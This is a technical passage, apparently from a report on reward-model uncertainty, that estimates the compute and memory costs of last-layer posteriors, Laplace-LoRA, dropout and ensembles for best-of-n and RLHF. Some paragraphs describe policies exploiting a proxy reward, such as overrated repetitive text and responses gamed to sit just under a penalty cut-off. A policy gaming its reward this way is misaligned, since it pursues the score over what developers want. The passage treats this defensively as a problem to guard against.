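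If developers send the experts only the most uncertain responses, they will miss the errors that the model is certain about. A random sample of high-scoring responses with narrow margins of uncertainty would find some of these errors, including biases that nobody had thought to look for. If experts would reject a tenth of such responses, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one of the rejects.

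## The cost of an uncertainty estimate per scored response

To find errors among confident, high-scoring responses, a developer first needs an uncertainty estimate for every response, and some estimates take thousands of times more computation than others. As a worked case, take a reward model with 8 billion parameters, an embedding of 4,096 numbers, a prompt of 100 tokens and a response of 400. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so scoring the response takes

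$$2 \times (8\times10^9) \times 500 = 8\times10^{12}$$

operations. On an accelerator that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second, that is 20 milliseconds. The weights take up 16 GB at 16-bit precision.

### The last layer

Computing the variance $z^\top H^{-1}z$ requires one multiplication of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by a vector. This takes about $3.4\times10^7$ operations, or four millionths of those in the forward pass. The stored inverse takes up 67 MB at 32-bit precision, and reading it from memory makes the delay somewhat longer than the arithmetic alone would. At 3 TB per second, the read takes 0.02 milliseconds, or a thousandth of the time for the forward pass, and responses scored in a batch can share one read.

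Zhang and colleagues give the same quadratic scaling for their estimate $U$, and Harrison and colleagues report that their variational layer adds almost no overhead. The classification version of that layer keeps a separate covariance matrix for every class, so a reward head, which has only one output, needs especially little memory. On the vocabulary layer of a DPO policy, with about 150,000 possible tokens, the classification version would need 10 TB.

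Other estimates that use only the embedding need just as little compute and memory. The 20 small heads in *RewardUQ*, each with two layers of 128 units, together take about $2.2\times10^7$ operations and 43 MB, slightly less than the Bayesian head. Compute and memory are therefore no reason to prefer a last-layer posterior to an ensemble of small heads.

The Gaussian-process head of Xu and colleagues requires more computation because they run both responses through the model together, in both orders, not because of its covariance matrix. Comparing one 400-token response with a reference of the same length means processing 1,800 tokens, which takes 3.6 times as many operations as scoring the response alone.

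### Gradients for every response

Laplace-LoRA's linearised variance requires the gradient of each response's score with respect to the adapter weights. In ordinary training, a backward pass takes about twice as many operations as a forward pass, half of them to compute gradients for the weights. Most weights are frozen here and need no gradients, so the backward pass takes about as many operations as the forward pass. The two passes together take about $1.6\times10^{13}$ operations per response. Computing the variance from the gradient adds only about $10^8$ more.

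Memory may be a bigger problem. A forward pass can discard each layer's intermediate values once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs many of them again. For a typical model of this size with 32 layers, storing these values takes roughly 1.5 GB per response, or 96 GB for a batch of 64. Saving only the input to each layer reduces this to 0.13 GB per response, but the model then has to repeat the forward pass to recover the rest, for a total of three passes.

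The code must also keep each response's gradient separate, because training code normally adds gradients up over a batch, and a variance for each response can't be computed from the sum. With 6 million adapter weights, each gradient takes 24 MB at 32-bit precision. To compute the variance of the gap between two scores, a developer also needs the reference response's gradient, but can store and reuse it for every response to the same prompt.

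Sampling adapters from the posterior avoids the backward pass but needs a full forward pass for each sample. Ten samples take five times as many operations as one forward and one backward pass together, and still give a noisy estimate of the standard deviation. Sampling is therefore worthwhile mainly when the scoring software can't compute gradients or memory is very tight.

A compromise that takes less compute and memory is to keep a posterior only over adapters in the upper layers. If these are the top 8 of 32 layers, the backward pass can stop after those 8, which cuts its operations and stored values to a quarter. The variance then leaves out uncertainty about the lower adapters.

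### What the published timings measure

Yang and colleagues timed the fitting of Laplace-LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, computing the curvature ten times over 10,000 training steps. They report about 10% extra time, though their figures for six datasets range from 1.8% to 13.6% and average 5.6%. Memory use rose by 1% to 5%. They estimate that the overhead in practice would be about 1%, because a developer needs to compute the curvature only once.

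That estimate probably doesn't carry over to reward models. The training run behind it processed 40,000 questions, four per step, which is about 36 epochs on the 1,119 training questions in ARC-Challenge. The curvature calculation adds little to a run of that length because it goes through the data only once. Reward models usually train for far fewer epochs, and *RewardUQ* uses only one. Since the curvature calculation needs a forward and a backward pass for each response, just as adapter training does, it could double the compute for a one-epoch run.

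The timings also don't show how computation time grows with the dataset. ARC-Easy has 2,251 training questions, twice as many as ARC-Challenge, but the curvature calculations added exactly 641 seconds on both. If the calculations had covered every question, they should have taken about twice as long on ARC-Easy. A developer with a large preference dataset could compute the curvature on a random sample of comparisons and scale it up, but the posterior would be noisier.

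None of these timings includes the backward pass needed to score a new response. *RewardUQ* reports its hardware, a machine with four processors and 378 GB of memory, but not the time per response or how much compute went to training and how much to scoring.

### Dropout before and after the backbone

With dropout throughout the network, each mask changes the computation from the first layer onwards, so 20 masks require 20 forward passes, or $1.6\times10^{14}$ operations. Running the passes one after another takes little extra memory.

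Applying dropout masks only to the final embedding lets all 20 scores share one backbone pass. With a linear head, computing the 20 scores from that embedding takes about 160,000 operations in total, far fewer than the Bayesian head needs. Adding a 4,096-by-4,096 layer between the masks and the head raises the total to about $7\times10^8$, still less than 0.01% of the operations in the forward pass.

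Masks just before the vocabulary layer of a DPO policy also share the backbone pass, but the vocabulary layer itself is huge. For each token of the response and each mask, it takes

$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 150{,}000 \approx 1.2\times10^9$$

operations. With 20 masks and 400 response tokens, the total is $9.8\times10^{12}$, more than the backbone pass. With a 100-token prompt, the break-even point is a response of about 190 tokens.

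The implicit reward also requires a forward pass through the reference policy and another 16 GB for its weights. The reference policy runs without dropout masks, so it adds the same amount to all 20 scores and doesn't affect their spread. A developer who needs only the uncertainty can leave it out. If the policy is a frozen model with a LoRA adapter, switching off the adapter gives the reference policy without a second copy of the weights.

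At small dropout rates, a developer may also be able to avoid sampling masks by using the earlier formula for the variance of a token's log probability. The formula needs a weighted average of the rows of the vocabulary matrix, which takes one more multiplication by that matrix instead of one for each mask. For 400 tokens, this multiplication takes about $5\times10^{11}$ operations, or 6% of a forward pass. Because the result is an approximation, a developer should compare it with sampled masks on a few hundred responses before relying on it.

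### Comparing the costs

The table uses the example of an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 62,000 comparisons. Its figures are estimates from operation counts, and actual times will depend on hardware, batch size and code. Extra time and memory are relative to scoring the response once with an ordinary reward model.

| Method | One-off fitting | Extra memory for scoring | Extra time per response | Can a developer add it to a finished reward model? |
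|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian last layer | 40 minutes | 67 MB | About 0.02 ms | Yes |
| 20 small heads on the embedding | 40 minutes, plus training the heads | 43 MB | About 0.02 ms | Yes |
| Laplace-LoRA, storing intermediate values | 80 minutes | 25 MB, plus 1.5 GB per response in the batch | 20 ms | Yes, if it has adapters |
| Laplace-LoRA, recomputing them | 2 hours | 25 MB, plus 0.13 GB per response in the batch | 40 ms | Yes, if it has adapters |
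| Ten adapters sampled from the Laplace posterior | 80 minutes | 240 MB | 180 ms | Yes, if it has adapters |
| Dropout on the embedding, 20 masks | None | Almost none | Under 0.01 ms | Only if trained with dropout |
| Dropout throughout, 20 masks | None | Almost none | 380 ms | Only if trained with dropout |
| Dropout in a DPO policy, 20 masks | A DPO training run | 17 GB | 46 ms | No |
| Ensemble of five LoRA adapters | Four more adapter training runs | 100 MB | 80 ms | No |
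| Ensemble of three full models | Two more full training runs | 32 GB | 40 ms | No |

Nearly all the fitting time for the Bayesian last layer goes into computing embeddings for the 124,000 training responses. Summing the curvature matrix takes about $2\times10^{12}$ operations and inverting it takes about $10^{11}$, which together is less than a single forward pass. If the developer trained the head on a frozen backbone and kept the embeddings, the fitting takes seconds.

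Adding a posterior to a finished reward model also requires the comparisons it was trained on. Someone who downloads the model may not have them, and a covariance fitted to other comparisons describes what those comparisons cover, not what the training data covered. A full fit on 26 million comparisons, the number used to train the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, would take one accelerator about 12 days just to compute the embeddings.

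The three-model ensemble adds twice as much time as Laplace-LoRA if Laplace-LoRA can keep intermediate values in memory, and the same amount if it has to recompute them. Laplace-LoRA's advantages over a small ensemble are therefore mostly shorter training and fewer stored weights. Dropout throughout the network is much slower than either, although developers often think of it as a faster substitute for an ensemble. Running dropout with three masks would take as long as running three models, but three scores give a very noisy estimate of the spread.

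### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

The Laplace-LoRA best-of-$n$ experiment scored 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts with a proxy reward model of only 70 million parameters. With an 8-billion-parameter proxy, scoring all 12.5 million responses once would take about 70 accelerator-hours. Computing a last-layer variance would add seconds. Laplace-LoRA would bring the total to about 140 hours, an ensemble of three models to 210, and dropout throughout the network to 1,400.

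In best-of-$n$, all the responses share a prompt, so the model can process the prompt once and reuse the result. In the example, this cuts each forward pass by a fifth. Laplace-LoRA benefits less because the adapters also act on the prompt's tokens, so each response's backward pass must go through those tokens again.

In reinforcement learning, scoring is a smaller part of the total computation. Suppose PPO uses a policy, a reference policy, a reward model and a value model with 8 billion parameters each, and trains the policy and the value model. Generating a response and running it through the other three models takes about as many operations as four passes. One training update takes about three more passes for the policy and three for the value model, for a total of ten. Laplace-LoRA would add about 10% to the operations, a three-model ensemble 20% and dropout throughout the network 190%.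 Because generation produces one token at a time, it usually takes a larger share of the time than of the operations, so the percentage increases in running time may be smaller.

Memory is scarcer during reinforcement learning because several large models are already loaded. Zhang and colleagues object to full ensembles mainly because of their memory use, and to LoRA ensembles because every sample needs a separate query to each adapter. The extra queries didn't lead to better policies in their experiments. On Anthropic HH, AdvPO won 65.5% of comparisons against a method that uses five LoRA adapters and lost 19%. On TL;DR, it won 84% and lost 16%. The two methods also use their uncertainty estimates differently, so these results don't isolate the quality of the estimates.

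AdvPO's penalty takes even less computation than a separate $U$ for each response. It multiplies each embedding by $M^{-1}g$, where $g$ is again the difference between the two average embeddings. If $g$ is estimated from a batch, the large multiplication by $M^{-1}$ happens once per batch, and each response then needs only about 8,000 operations. The reference responses also need a forward pass, but their embeddings stay fixed while the policy trains.

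### Saving the costly estimate for a few candidates

In best-of-$n$ sampling, a developer can save compute by scoring every response normally and estimating uncertainty only for the highest-scoring ones. The simplest version keeps a fixed shortlist, such as the top 100, and picks the response with the highest penalised score. This fails when the whole shortlist is overrated. If 1% of 12,500 responses are repetitive text that the proxy scores above everything else, they fill the first 125 places. The developer then ends up with repetitive text however large the penalty is, because the highest-scoring sensible response ranks 126th and is not on the shortlist.

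A stopping rule avoids this problem. Penalties are never negative, so a response's penalised score can't exceed its original score. The developer computes penalties in descending order of original score and stops when the next original score is below the best penalised score so far. Suppose the first three responses score 7.1, 3.4 and 3.0, with penalties of 5.0, 1.2 and 0.4. Their penalised scores are 2.1, 2.2 and 2.6. If the fourth response scores 2.5, neither it nor any later response can beat the third, so the developer chooses the third, just as they would have after computing every penalty.

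The saving depends on the size of the penalties. The table assumes 12,500 Gaussian scores and penalties of about the same size for every response. The first stage doesn't keep the values that a backward pass needs, so Laplace-LoRA takes two more passes for each response it examines.

| Typical penalty, in standard deviations of the scores | Responses examined | Extra operations: Laplace-LoRA | Extra operations: dropout throughout, 20 masks |
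|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 23 | 0.4% | 4% |
| 2 | About 360 | 6% | 57% |
| 3 | About 2,300 | 37% | 370% |

The search also takes longer when many high-scoring responses have large penalties, so it is slowest on the prompts where the proxy is easiest to exploit. Capping the number of responses examined keeps the compute predictable but brings back the risk of a shortlist with no good answer. When the search reaches the cap, it is safer to send the prompt to a person or fall back on a smaller $n$. With dropout, the rule also requires subtracting the spread from the ordinary score rather than from the average score across masks, which can be higher.

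For Laplace-LoRA, the last layer's variance can shorten the search without changing its result. The method treats layers as independent, so its total variance is a sum of one non-negative term per layer. If the posterior includes the reward head, the head's term is a lower bound on the total, and computing it requires no backward pass. The developer can first subtract a penalty based on this term from every score, then sort by the result and apply the same stopping rule.

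This shortcut doesn't work for every use of uncertainty. A developer who wants the most uncertain responses, for example to decide which ones to label, can't exclude a response just because its score is low.

It is also risky in reinforcement learning, where every response's reward affects the policy. If the developer computes a penalty only for responses that score above 5, and the penalty is usually 2, a response that scores 5.1 would usually receive a reward of 3.1, while one that scores 4.9 would receive 4.9. Training would push the policy towards overrated responses that score just under the cut-off. The developer could avoid this incentive by running the compute-intensive estimate on a random sample of responses, only to monitor training. Using Laplace-LoRA on 1% of responses this way would add about 0.2% to the run's total operations.
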